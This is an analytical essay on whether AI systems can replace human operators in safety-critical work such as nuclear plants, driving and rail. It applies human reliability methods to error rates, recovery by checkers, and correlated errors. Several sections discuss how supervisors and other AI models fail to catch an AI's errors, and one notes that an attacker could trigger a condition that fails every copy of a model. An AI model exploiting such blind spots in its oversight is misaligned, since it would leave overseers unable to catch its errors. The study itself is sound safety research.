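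In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman starts from a rate of about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. He uses the 3/*n* rule to calculate that a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse than that rate. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 rides a week and would have needed about 20 years at that pace to drive that far. It grew much faster, and by June 2026 it had driven 90% of the distance.

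Waymo still says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it includes them in its serious-injury figure rather than reporting them separately. How close it is to having enough miles depends on the human rate used for comparison. At one fatal crash per 45 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 6 in 271.3 million miles, and a fleet with no more than 1 could show that it was safer. At one per 100 million, they would be expected to have 2.7, and even a fleet with none would fall just short of a significant result, because human drivers would have a 7% chance of having none over the same distance.

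Those cases are easier because the fleet has almost no fatal crashes. A fleet with half the human rate would have to drive about 880 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement over the first human rate, or 1.9 billion miles for the second.

The software also changes while the miles accumulate. Koopman objects that adding up miles from different versions assumes that no update introduces a new defect. Waymo combines its versions because splitting the miles would leave too few for each, and says that studies of other car safety systems do the same. Combining them is reasonable for measuring what the fleet has done so far, but the total is weaker evidence about the next version. A power plant that updates an AI system would have the same problem, with far fewer trials to draw on.

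Waymo provided some indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the test included only crashes that people had caused or failed to avoid, so it cannot reveal crashes that only an automated car would have.

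### Other self-driving systems

Waymo's record is weak evidence about other companies' safety. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable or possibly reportable crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023. They could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because only Waymo had published suitable mileage. A company with bad results has less reason to publish, so the available crash rates may not be typical of the industry.

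At least one system has done far worse than people. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills and had 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the average human rate. Autoware.Universe and Waymo's software both aim to drive without human supervision, so a buyer could not tell from that description which one meets a parity target.

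### A driverless train in the Netherlands

There is much less evidence for rail. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a Dutch passenger train drove itself between Hengelo and Enschede and in the yards at either end. From June to September 2025, it completed 49 autonomous runs, covering about 392 km in under ten hours of driving. It shared the line with normal traffic but carried no passengers. A safety driver was on board, the runs took place by day and mostly in good weather, and the testers deliberately left out equipment failures and emergencies.

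The train followed its orders, coupled to other trains and stopped for obstacles. The team tested its stopping by driving it at 20 km/h toward a mannequin on a yard track. In separate tests with the train standing still, its cameras detected people at 50 to 70 m, which is more than enough for a yard. On the main line, at 125 km/h, a train covers 70 m in two seconds. No human driver could stop in that distance either, so a fair test at full speed would have to count something other than collisions, such as missed signals.

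Even if all 49 runs had gone perfectly, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 6% per run. The trial therefore could not rule out that the train fails as often as a driver who makes a serious mistake on one journey in twenty. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take 3,000 runs without a failure, about 24,000 km, and the runs would need to include darkness, snow and broken equipment. The trial showed that the parts of the system can work together on a real railway, but it was too small to show that the system is as reliable as a human driver.

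### Language models doing analysts' work

Two recent studies gave language models work that safety analysts normally do. In *From Checklists to Chatbots* (2025), Hildebrandt and Arigi, of the institute that runs the Halden project, asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent two accident scenarios in which a steam generator tube bursts, one simple and one complicated. The model then analysed the crew's likely errors with the IDHEAS-ECA method, and two experts in that method reviewed the result.

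The accident scenarios were technically coherent, but the analysis was not fit for a regulator. The model skipped required steps, including the task analysis, and mixed in terms from other methods. It also divided the crew's response too finely. For example, it treated cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as separate failure events, although operators alternate between the two and each affects the other.

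This is evidence of where an older model went wrong, but it gives no error rate for the model or for people. The reviewers compared one analysis with the method's rules, not with a human analyst's work. In the exercises described earlier, human teams also divided tasks differently and misread instructions. The model also worked without any plant's procedures or data, which a human analyst would collect first.

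Jang's study allows a closer comparison, because a language model did the same reading job as Teoh and colleagues. Using written rules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 27% of the incidents reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 22% for the human readers. Neither set of judgments is a ground truth, but police involvement offers a rough check, on which the people did better. Police were involved in 68% of the incidents the people called reportable and 16% of those they called not reportable, compared with 50% and 13% for the model. The model can, however, continue the work as new reports arrive. It covered crashes up to 2026, whereas Teoh and colleagues describe reading every report by hand as unsustainable.

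### Average accuracy and consistency

A single accuracy score doesn't show whether a system will succeed at the same task every time. For example, two systems could both be right 90% of the time but fail in different patterns. System A has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task. System B always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth.

| | System A | System B |
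|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks it gets right ten times out of ten | 35% | 90% |
| Tasks it gets right at least once in ten attempts | nearly 100% | 90% |

If *p* is the chance of success on a given task and the attempts are independent, the chance of *k* successes in a row is $p^k$. Averaged over all tasks, this is never less than the average accuracy raised to the same power:

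$$E[p^k] \ge \left(E[p]\right)^k$$

The two sides are equal only when every task is equally hard for the system, as for System A. A system with 90% accuracy could therefore do anywhere from 35% to 90% of tasks correctly ten times in a row. Finding the true share requires running the same tasks repeatedly.

System B resembles GPT-5 in METR's repeated runs, and a few trials would show where it is weak. System A would leave a valve shut in about one in ten jobs, with no pattern that people could use to predict the error, although a second attempt would usually correct it.

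A system can also change its answer when irrelevant details change. Jang tested this by making small changes to 50 crash descriptions. When a change should have made a crash more reportable, such as adding an injury, the model's verdict moved the right way in 94% to 100% of cases. But when the change should have made no difference, the verdict stayed the same in only 82% of cases. Renaming the company altered it 14% of the time. Some of this variation may have appeared even if Jang had run the model twice on the same text. Either way, an error rate measured on one set of work orders may not hold when somebody rewrites them.

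### How many people make a human baseline

The driving studies include practically every driver in a city, so chance differences between individuals hardly matter. A plant that tests its own staff might have five operators. If each does 200 simulated tasks, the plant has 1,000 results, but these are worth much less than one result each from 1,000 people. The effective number of results is approximately

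$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *N* is the total number of results, *m* is the number per person, and *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. Suppose operators fail 10% of the time on average and most of them have personal failure rates between 6% and 14%, which makes *ρ* about 0.02. The five operators' 1,000 results are then worth about 200. Fifty operators doing 20 tasks each would also produce 1,000 results, worth about 725.

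The AI side of the test does not need this correction if the plant will use exactly the version it tested, since there is only one "individual" to measure. This is one reason a test with a handful of people and thousands of AI runs can look more precise than it is. The AI system's rate may be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point, while the human rate depends on who was on shift.

Testing people and an AI system on the same cases can reduce the number needed for a reliable comparison. This is practical for tasks such as reading medical scans, where a hospital can show the same image to both. Suppose doctors miss 1% of findings and an AI system misses 0.5%. If they read separate sets of cases, a reliable comparison needs about 4,700 cases for each. If they read the same cases, and the system misses only findings that the doctors also miss, about 1,600 are enough, because the cases on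 which they agree no longer add noise. If their mistakes are unrelated, using the same cases barely reduces the number needed.

A doctor who normally sees earlier scans and the patient's history will do worse in a test that withholds them. The correct answer also has to come from a source other than doctors' readings of the images, such as a biopsy or later follow-up. If a panel of doctors decides what each image shows, anything the AI system finds that the panel missed counts as an error.

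## Errors that are caught before they do harm

The fourth premise of the replacement argument is that people and equipment will catch the AI system's errors as often as they caught the person's. In a THERP event tree, the analyst shows recovery as an extra fork after an error. One branch leads back to the correct path and the other leads to failure, so

$$P(\text{uncorrected error}) = \text{HEP} \times P(\text{recovery fails})$$

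Suppose a technician forgets to reopen a valve 3 times in 1,000, and a colleague who checks the work misses one shut valve in ten. The probability that the valve stays shut is then 0.003 × 0.1, or 0.0003. If a machine replaces the technician and has the same error rate of 0.003, the plant is as safe as before only if someone or something still catches nine in ten of the machine's errors.

### How errors come to light

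An error is most reliably recovered when it blocks a later step. If nobody can do step 5 of a procedure without first doing step 4, Swain and Guttmann treat a missed step 4 as always recovered. Operators sometimes notice a mistake from the work itself. In one of Swain and Guttmann's examples, an operator has to restore three valves and misremembers one of their numbers. An experienced operator will probably realise that the number belongs to the wrong valve, but an operator who has forgotten the third valve altogether has no such clue. A program that opens valves by remote command may also miss a wrong number unless its designers have given it a way to check what each valve is for.

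Alarms can help with forgotten steps. In Bell and Swain's example of a coolant leak, the crew has about a 0.01 chance of forgetting to respond as a water tank runs low. An alarm then sounds among several others, and the crew has a 0.05 chance of overlooking it. The chance of both lapses is about 0.0005. But the alarm doesn't help a crew that misreads the pressure, so it improves the whole response only a little.

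An operator walking round the plant may also find an error days later. Bell and Swain consider this possibility for valves left shut after maintenance but not for emergencies. Swain and Guttmann give people little or no credit for checking their own work, and they tell analysts to judge in each case how much the error itself reduces the person's chance of noticing it.

### What a second person adds

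The 1980 draft of the handbook has separate values for different kinds of check.

| Kind of check | Probability of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Hands-on check, such as taking a measurement | 0.01 |
| One-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 0.05 |
| Routine check with a written list | 0.10 |
| Routine check without a written list | 0.20 |
| Second routine check of the same work | 0.50 |
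| Supervisor who assumes that staff carried out a spoken instruction | 0.90 |

Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors and from their own experience in weapons production. The inspectors found between 30% and 90% of defects. They did worst when 1% or fewer of the items were defective, when they only had to look at the items, and when they had to watch for several kinds of defect at once.

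Adding more checkers helps less and less. In one experiment, electronics inspectors found 45% of the defects on the first inspection and about 15% more on each of the next two, but almost nothing new after the sixth. These inspectors knew they were in an experiment and saw it as a challenge. Swain and Guttmann expect less effort in a working plant, where a second or third checker may regard the job as make-work, so they give no credit for more than two checkers. With two checkers, the probability that the valve stays shut is 0.003 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.00015.

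A checker who trusts a colleague's work often misses even an obvious error because they don't expect one, though they may take extra care with a novice's work. Checkers are likely to treat an AI system with a long clean record like a trusted colleague, even in situations it handles badly.

All these values apply only if the check takes place. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the required torque for a bolt and watch the assembler apply it. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler what the torque should be. The assembler tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector, not the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed that this check caught the usual 90% of errors would underestimate the chance of an uncorrected error by a factor of ten.

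The consultancy Human Reliability summarises a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues of hospital nurses who were required to double-check medicines. The nurses double-checked more than 90% of the time, but the two checks were independent in only 1% of cases, and mandatory double-checking had no significant association with medication errors. A plant that counts second signatures could therefore greatly overestimate how many of an AI system's errors its staff will catch.

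According to a procedures checklist in the handbook, up to three-quarters of undetected errors in setting valves, switches and similar items arise when workers restore equipment after maintenance, because independent checks are less common then. In the shut-valve example, a plant should therefore be especially careful about assuming that someone will check the work well.

### Error rates before and after correction

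An HEP may include or exclude errors that are corrected before they do harm, which is called recovery. Bell and Swain advise analysts to leave out most recovery at first, which makes the estimates too high, and to add it only for accident sequences that then look important. The analyst can stop once a sequence no longer looks important, even if other kinds of recovery are possible. A finished risk assessment can therefore contain HEPs that account for none, some or all of the possible recovery. HEPs based on plants' event reports tend to leave out slips that operators corrected at once.

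In a hypothetical example, a technician turns the wrong valve 4 times in 1,000 jobs and notices 3 of the mistakes, while an AI system picks the wrong valve 2 times in 1,000 jobs and notices neither mistake.

| | Technician | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before self-correction | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Errors left when the job is finished | 0.001 | 0.002 |

On first attempts, the AI system makes half as many errors as the technician (0.002 against an HEP of 0.004), but it leaves twice as many valves wrong, because the technician's rate falls to 0.001 once errors are caught and corrected. A developer who compares only the first-attempt rates will approve a system that makes the plant worse. If the finished system also reads back the valve's position and corrects three errors in four, its final rate is 0.0005, half the technician's.

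### Rescues that an error rate leaves out

Operators also correct problems caused by equipment or other people. A PRA includes some of these corrections, such as starting a backup cooling system, if the analyst anticipated them. The HEP for reopening a valve includes none of them. A plant that removes the technician therefore loses these corrections as well as avoiding the technician's errors, but only the errors appear in the comparison.

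NASA has estimated how much accident counts may leave out about airline pilots, using worldwide jet flights from 2007 to 2016. There were 244 million departures and 388 accidents. Earlier research implicated human error in up to 80% of accidents, which would be up to 310 of the 388. Observers on normal flights found that pilots intervened to manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of them, which would be about 48.8 million flights over the same period.

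$$\frac{48{,}800{,}000}{310} \approx 157{,}000$$

Pilots therefore dealt with a malfunction about 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed. *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024), an article from the North American pilots' union ALPA, cites this figure and concludes that pilots create safety every day. BALPA, the British pilots' union, says the true number is probably much higher, because the calculation covers only malfunctions and not, for example, bad weather or other people's mistakes.

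The ratio is less informative than it looks because it compares interventions with accidents, although most interventions probably did not prevent one. It also does not show how serious the malfunctions were. The 80% figure comes from studies of civil and military aviation, not of these 388 accidents, and it covers human error in general, while the interventions are all by pilots. The exact percentage matters little, since using 70% would give a ratio of about 180,000. Holbrook, a researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center, calls the calculation "a thought experiment".

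The calculation lacks the number of accidents that pilots averted. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, a joint study by NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, states that "little or no quantitative data exists" on this. The study put crews in a Boeing 737-800 simulator to find out what pilots contribute when the hydraulics fail. This approach is better than counting interventions because a researcher could give an automated system the same failures and see how many it survives.

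The ratio gives a break-even point. If one intervention in 157,000 averted an accident, pilots prevented as many accidents as human error helped to cause. If the true share were one in 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, pilots would have averted 48,800 accidents in ten years. An automated pilot that made no errors of its own would get a perfect score on a parity test that counted only pilots' errors. But if it failed in 1% of those 48,800 emergencies, it would have had 488 accidents, compared with the 310 it eliminated.

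Holbrook and Null point out that most of what people know about human performance in aviation comes from studying rare errors and failures. Holbrook thinks this affects design decisions. He cites Uber's 2016 plan for flying taxis, which sought full autonomy as quickly as possible to reach the safest state, and argues that the plan assumes human operators make flying less safe. That assumption could be right for a particular aircraft or task, but accident statistics can't establish it because they leave out the flights on which people prevented an accident.

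### When the operator stays to supervise

A plant can have the operator supervise the AI system to try to keep catching errors before they do harm. It then needs a human error probability for supervision. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) describes three problems in estimating one.

The first difficulty is fitting AI into HRA methods, whose fixed lists of task types and performance shaping factors do not include it. Nobody fully understands how a system with billions of parameters reaches its decisions, so it may lead people into errors that no analyst has listed. If the system keeps learning, the analysis soon goes out of date. A plant can avoid this by freezing the version it has tested, but Skogstad and colleagues note that a system has to keep learning to reach its full capability.

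A second problem is that the operator's work changes. As the system improves, operators rely on it more, practise less and get bored. They gradually stop taking part in decisions that still formally include them, and the analyst would have to quantify a change that may take months. Skogstad and colleagues warn that it is easy to be too optimistic about people who hardly ever act but must take over when needed. Automation can also add work. Skogstad and colleagues cite a complaint by Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, that a late change of runway now means resetting several systems, when a skilled pilot could work it out faster unaided.

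The third problem is that the system can affect reliability indirectly. Staff may misunderstand what it can do, and their training has to keep up as it changes. The system may also change how many people the plant employs, the standing of their profession and the culture of the workplace. HRA methods have no obvious multiplier for effects such as a loss of professional status.

Analysts could partly solve the first problem by using existing factors. SPAR-H's factor for displays and controls, for instance, covers software, and other methods have factors for complexity, training and teamwork. But nobody chose the multipliers with AI in mind. Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new task types and factors made for AI, and they suggest that its arrival may be a good reason to adopt methods that simulate the operator over time. Simulation seems better suited than a single HEP to modelling a slow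 loss of attention, though it would need data on how fast attention declines.

### Proposals from 2026

At PSAM 18, a risk assessment conference held in Pittsburgh in July 2026, Bye was more confident about the existing methods. Most modern HRA methods start from the human, and Bye argues that analysts can still use them to study a person's role alongside new technology. He doubts that AI will add kinds of failure that ordinary automation does not. This is plausible, since a person supervising either can miss a warning or act too late, but it is much less plausible that these failures will be equally probable with both. Bye himself asks whether analysts can still assume that people will be able to intervene after a long period of only monitoring, and whether a generation that has only ever monitored will have the skill.

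His main safeguard is confinement. If a machine-learning controller has limited inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for exactly that use, and a conventional safety system can shut the process down if the controller fails. The plant's safety claim then depends on the conventional system, not the AI. This recovery does not require anyone to stay alert, so it fits the fourth premise much better than supervision does. Confinement works for a controller that keeps the water in a tank at the right level, but is harder to apply to an AI system that advises operators on what has gone wrong, because they may or may not believe its opinion.

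*Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, a paper by Jafarli and Al-Douri at the same conference, applied an HRA method called Phoenix to the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX. The automation was conventional software, not machine learning. A faulty sensor led it to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The pilots stopped the software by cutting the electrical power to the system that moved the stabiliser, as their checklist required. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's wheel by hand. They switched the power back on, and the software pushed the nose down once more before the aircraft crashed.

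Jafarli and Al-Douri find 13 failures by the crew, nine of them in taking action. They calculate that high stress and poor attention raise the probability of operating the control column wrongly while holding it from 0.00029 to 0.0008. They take their probabilities and multipliers from a general model, not from counts of pilots' errors, so these figures illustrate the method more than they measure how often pilots fail. They propose that later research also define failure modes and error probabilities for the AI system, and analyse it together with the crew. The crash supports this proposal, because the 13 failures are all the crew's, but the emergency began with software that relied on a single sensor and that the pilots' training had not mentioned.

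### How many errors a supervisor might miss

None of these three papers measures how often supervisors miss an AI system's errors, and neither does *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), a European study of trains that drive themselves while a driver watches. Based on an analysis of Swedish drivers' tasks, Dressler and colleagues expect more boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. In a Dutch simulation, traffic controllers' workload rose because the automated trains' information did not match the controllers' own systems and procedures. An operator with too little to do may therefore depend on an overloaded colleague elsewhere.

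The closest measurements here come from factory inspectors, who missed between 10% and 70% of defects. They did worst when defects were rare and they were looking passively, and someone supervising a good AI system works under the same conditions. The table applies the inspectors' range of miss rates to a machine that errs a third as often as the technician it replaces.

| Who does the job | Error rate | Share of errors the checker misses | Uncorrected errors |
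|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 0.003 | 10% | 0.0003 |
| Machine | 0.001 | 10% | 0.0001 |
| Machine | 0.001 | 30% | 0.0003 |
| Machine | 0.001 | 70% | 0.0007 |

The machine's advantage disappears once the checker misses three errors in ten. If the checker misses errors at the inspectors' worst rate, the plant has more than twice as many uncorrected errors as before. This may be too pessimistic, because the technician already made errors less than 1% of the time, and Swain and Guttmann still thought a miss rate of 10% reasonable. They thought so because nuclear checkers are more active than factory inspectors and know what they are looking for. That reason would no longer apply in a plant that turns its checkers into passive monitors.

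It could measure the rate itself by planting errors in the system's output during simulator sessions. If supervisors missed 30 of 100 planted errors, the true rate would probably lie between about 20% and 40%. Supervisors would tend to miss fewer errors in the test than at work, where errors are much rarer. Bye suggests a similar "wild idea", as he calls it, of having a language model mix bad advice with good so that operators stay active. That might keep them alert, but in a running plant somebody could follow the bad advice.

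### AI systems as checkers

AI can also do the checking. It does not get bored, and it can check every job as thoroughly at night as during the day. The gain could be largest where people hardly check at all. Swain and Guttmann estimate that an operator forgets a single spoken instruction to restore a valve once in 1,000 times and that the supervisor misses 90% of those errors, so the probability of an uncaught error is 0.0009. With an AI checker that read the valve's position after every job and missed one error in ten, it would be 0.0001. The technician would still go to the valve and might notice other problems, such as a nearby leak.

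Such a checker must not raise too many false alarms. Suppose it finds 90% of errors but also flags 2% of the jobs that staff did correctly. In 1,000 jobs with 3 errors, it will flag about 3 real errors and 20 good jobs. Staff who find that nearly nine in ten warnings are false may soon stop checking the flagged jobs. This calculation doesn't show whether the AI checker would miss the same errors as the people or programs it checks.

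Logs are another advantage of using AI for the job itself. A technician's slip may leave no trace, but a program can record every command and every reading, and reviewers then have both the errors and the opportunities for error. Faster discovery also reduces the harm from a latent error. Suppose maintenance leaves a valve shut with a probability of 0.003 and a test 30 days later reveals it. The valve is then unavailable 0.3% of the time on average. If a daily review of the log finds 90% of these errors within a day, the unavailability falls to

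$$0.003 \times \frac{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30}{30} \approx 0.0004$$

That is nearly an eightfold improvement with no change in the error rate. The improvement depends on the log showing the valve's actual position. If the log records only the command to open it, a valve that has stuck shut will look the same in the log as one that has opened.

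## Errors that occur together

The fifth premise of the replacement argument is that the AI system's errors will not cluster more than the person's did. Errors can cluster within one plant, when a checker misses exactly the jobs that went wrong, or across many plants on the same day. A human error probability (HEP) is an average, so it does not measure either kind of clustering.

In Kelly and Boring's two-valve example, an operator who misses one valve has an even chance of missing the other. In Swain and Guttmann's more extreme case, an operator who forgets to open one of two neighbouring valves always forgets the other. If the chance of forgetting the first is 0.01, the chance that both stay shut is also 0.01, a hundred times higher than if the errors were independent.

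### Five levels of dependence

Analysts rarely have data on how often one error follows another, so a THERP analyst chooses from five levels of dependence. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016) gives the formulas, in which *N* is the probability that the second task would fail if it were independent of the first. The last column of the table assumes that the first task also has an HEP of 0.001.

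| Dependence | Chance of a second failure after a first | Value for *N* = 0.001 | Chance that both tasks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.051 | 0.00005 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.144 | 0.00014 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

Each formula is a weighted average of certain failure and independent failure. Under low dependence, the second failure follows automatically one time in 20 and otherwise occurs with probability *N*. When *N* is 0.001, even low dependence makes a second failure 51 times as likely as it would be under independence. A more careful second person hardly helps, since cutting *N* to 0.0001 only lowers the probability of a second failure from 0.051 to 0.050.

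If both tasks have the same error probability, the weight on certain failure (1/20, 1/7 or 1/2) is also the correlation between the two errors. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent, and 1 means that they always occur together. Researchers usually report how strongly AI systems' errors correlate, so the systems can be placed roughly on the THERP scale.

Boring and Gertman distinguish two sources of dependence. Dependence is direct when the outcome of one task affects the next. A first failure might make an operator anxious and more likely to err again, or it might set off an alarm that makes the operator more careful. Dependence is indirect when a condition changes how the tasks are related. For example, operators under stress might start leaving decisions to the shift supervisor, so that one person's mistake affects several tasks.

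### Minimum joint probabilities

Multiplying small HEPs soon gives probabilities too low to defend. If three people each miss a problem once in a thousand times, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in a billion times. A shared cause that the analyst left out, such as a misprint in the procedure all three follow, is almost certainly more likely than that.

Analysts therefore set a minimum joint HEP, a floor for the combined probability of several human errors in one accident sequence. With a floor of 0.00001, a calculated probability of one in a billion would be raised to one in 100,000. Analysts choose the floor by judgment, but it limits how much safety a plant can claim by requiring more signatures on a form.

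The same floor makes sense for AI. A developer might run three automated checks in a row, each of which misses one error in a thousand, and multiply the three figures to get one in a billion. If all three checks run the same model, the probability that they all miss an error could be close to one in a thousand.

### Why a second copy is a poor check

Copies of an AI model share their weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. Swain and Guttmann mention a similar human mistake, in which a technician who sets up the test equipment wrongly can go on to miscalibrate every sensor tested with it.

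In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 language models approve or reject items in four tasks, such as checking code or mathematical solutions. They ran each model several times, with a setting that lets its answers vary. They estimated the correlation between the hidden scores that would produce such votes, which is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. For repeated runs of one model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking the majority vote of three runs brought almost no improvement.

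*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same small model had a correlation of about 0.91.

Suppose a model makes an error in one job in 1,000. A human checker who misses one error in ten would leave one job in 10,000 wrong. If the checker is a second copy of the model, with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.9, it misses about nine errors in ten and leaves about nine jobs in 10,000 wrong. A second copy may do better if it has different information or a different task, such as comparing the valve's position with the work order.

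### The same error at a thousand sites

Suppose a rare condition, such as an unusual disturbance on the power grid, appears at 1,000 sites at once, and the operator or program in charge of each site mishandles it with probability 0.001. The table compares independent operators, identical copies of one program that always fail together, and five unrelated programs that each run 200 sites.

| | Independent operators | Identical copies | Five unrelated programs |
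|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of sites that fail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no site fails | 37% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Usual number of failures, if there are any | 1 or 2 | 1,000 | 200 |

All three arrangements meet an HEP target of 0.001. A country could probably cope with losing one or two sites, but losing all 1,000 would be a different kind of disaster. Buying from five suppliers instead of one reduces the worst likely failure from 1,000 sites to 200, but the smaller failure is five times as likely as the larger one.

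Testing one copy of a program does not reveal the risk that all copies will fail together. If the program always responds to a given condition in the same way, an error rate of 0.001 means that it fails every time under one condition in a thousand. A developer can run 3,000 varied scenarios without a failure, and the next condition to affect every copy at once may still make them all fail. An attacker who found such a condition could also create it deliberately.

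Identical copies have an advantage, however, if the condition reaches the sites one after another. Staff who notice the first failure can tell every other site to stop using the program in that situation. At most one site then fails, and the average number of failures drops from 1 to 0.001. A warning about one forgetful operator does much less to prevent errors by the other 999. But alerting the other sites only works if the first failure is visible, and a valve left shut may go unnoticed for a month.

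Nuclear engineers already study shared failures in conventional software. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) groups digital components that share an input, a functional requirement or a design, and defines a probability that the components in each group fail together. The paper presents its analyses as demonstrations based on limited design and test information. A risk assessment could treat copies of an AI model the same way, with a separate entry for their joint failure.

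### How often different models make the same mistakes

A plant could use a different company's model as the checker. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly show that models from different companies make many of the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single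 model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote could not identify which one.

Li and Hai give a formula for how much voting can achieve. If every model has accuracy *p* and the hidden scores have correlation *ρ*, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as the number of models grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For openly available models from different families, *ρ* was about 0.6. If each model is right 80% of the time, even an unlimited number of them would still be wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one model. Shared errors thus set a minimum for voting, much as a minimum joint HEP does for a chain of human checks.

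It may be possible to pick models whose errors overlap less. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a file-compression program could compress their answers together, after allowing for the mix of characters each model used. Texts that share patterns compress better together. A chance-corrected measure of shared wrong answers fell from 0.17 for the most similar pairs of models to 0.09 for the least similar. The measure did not vary with similarity in meaning, staying at 0.14 from the most similar pairs to the least. Nobody has yet shown that choosing checkers this way makes a combined system more reliable.

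### Whether stronger models share more mistakes

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even after controlling for developer and size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. They corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and compared models only with others of similar ability from different developers. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

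More recent models also tend to be wrong on the same questions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, slightly above THERP's "high" dependence. Two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be, so when one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. Checking one model's judgments against another's would therefore have caught only about 40% of its errors. A coin toss would have caught half, but it would also have rejected half of the correct answers.

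Errors were less correlated, at 0.21, among ten judges built from five smaller, openly available models. These ten were still equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges, by the same formula that applies to repeated tests of a few operators. The correlation was lowest, at 0.07, between the strongest models and the smaller ones.

A weaker model can therefore be a useful checker, but it is likely to reject more correct answers. A rough calculation from Hossain and colleagues' averages suggests that a small model would catch about 57% of a strong model's errors, compared with 50% for another strong model. But the small model would also reject about a third of the strong model's correct answers, compared with 6% for the other strong model.

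Errors in the tests may explain part of the agreement between strong models. Suppose 3% of a two-choice test's answer key is wrong, and two models each truly err on 5% of questions, independently of each other. Both will usually be marked wrong on the faulty questions, and this alone gives their recorded errors a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the answers at random and found little effect on the correlation among the ten smaller judges. But those judges make so many errors of their own that the result is weak evidence about models that are right 92% of the time.

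The trend also has exceptions. In a second test by Hossain and colleagues, on the safety of responses, three Gemini models had about the same correlation as the smaller models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 tasks, although the weaker models in that study averaged 0.90 with one another. A plant would have to measure the overlap on its own tasks. None of these studies covers errors as rare as one in a thousand, where the correlation could be quite different.

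### People are not independent either

Real operators are less independent than the 1,000 in the example, because they learn from similar courses, follow similar procedures and read similar displays. Boring and Gertman describe a 2010 fire at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina, where earlier simulator training had taught the crew to expect the wrong response from the plant. Any other crew with that training could have made the same mistake. A gauge that sticks at a plausible value, as in the Halden experiments, can also mislead one crew after another.

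Human errors can also cluster this way, and an HEP may not show it. Suppose that one condition in 2,000 misleads half of all operators. It adds only 0.00025 to their average error rate, but if it arose at 1,000 sites at once, about 500 would fail. A fair comparison therefore looks at how much AI errors cluster relative to human errors.

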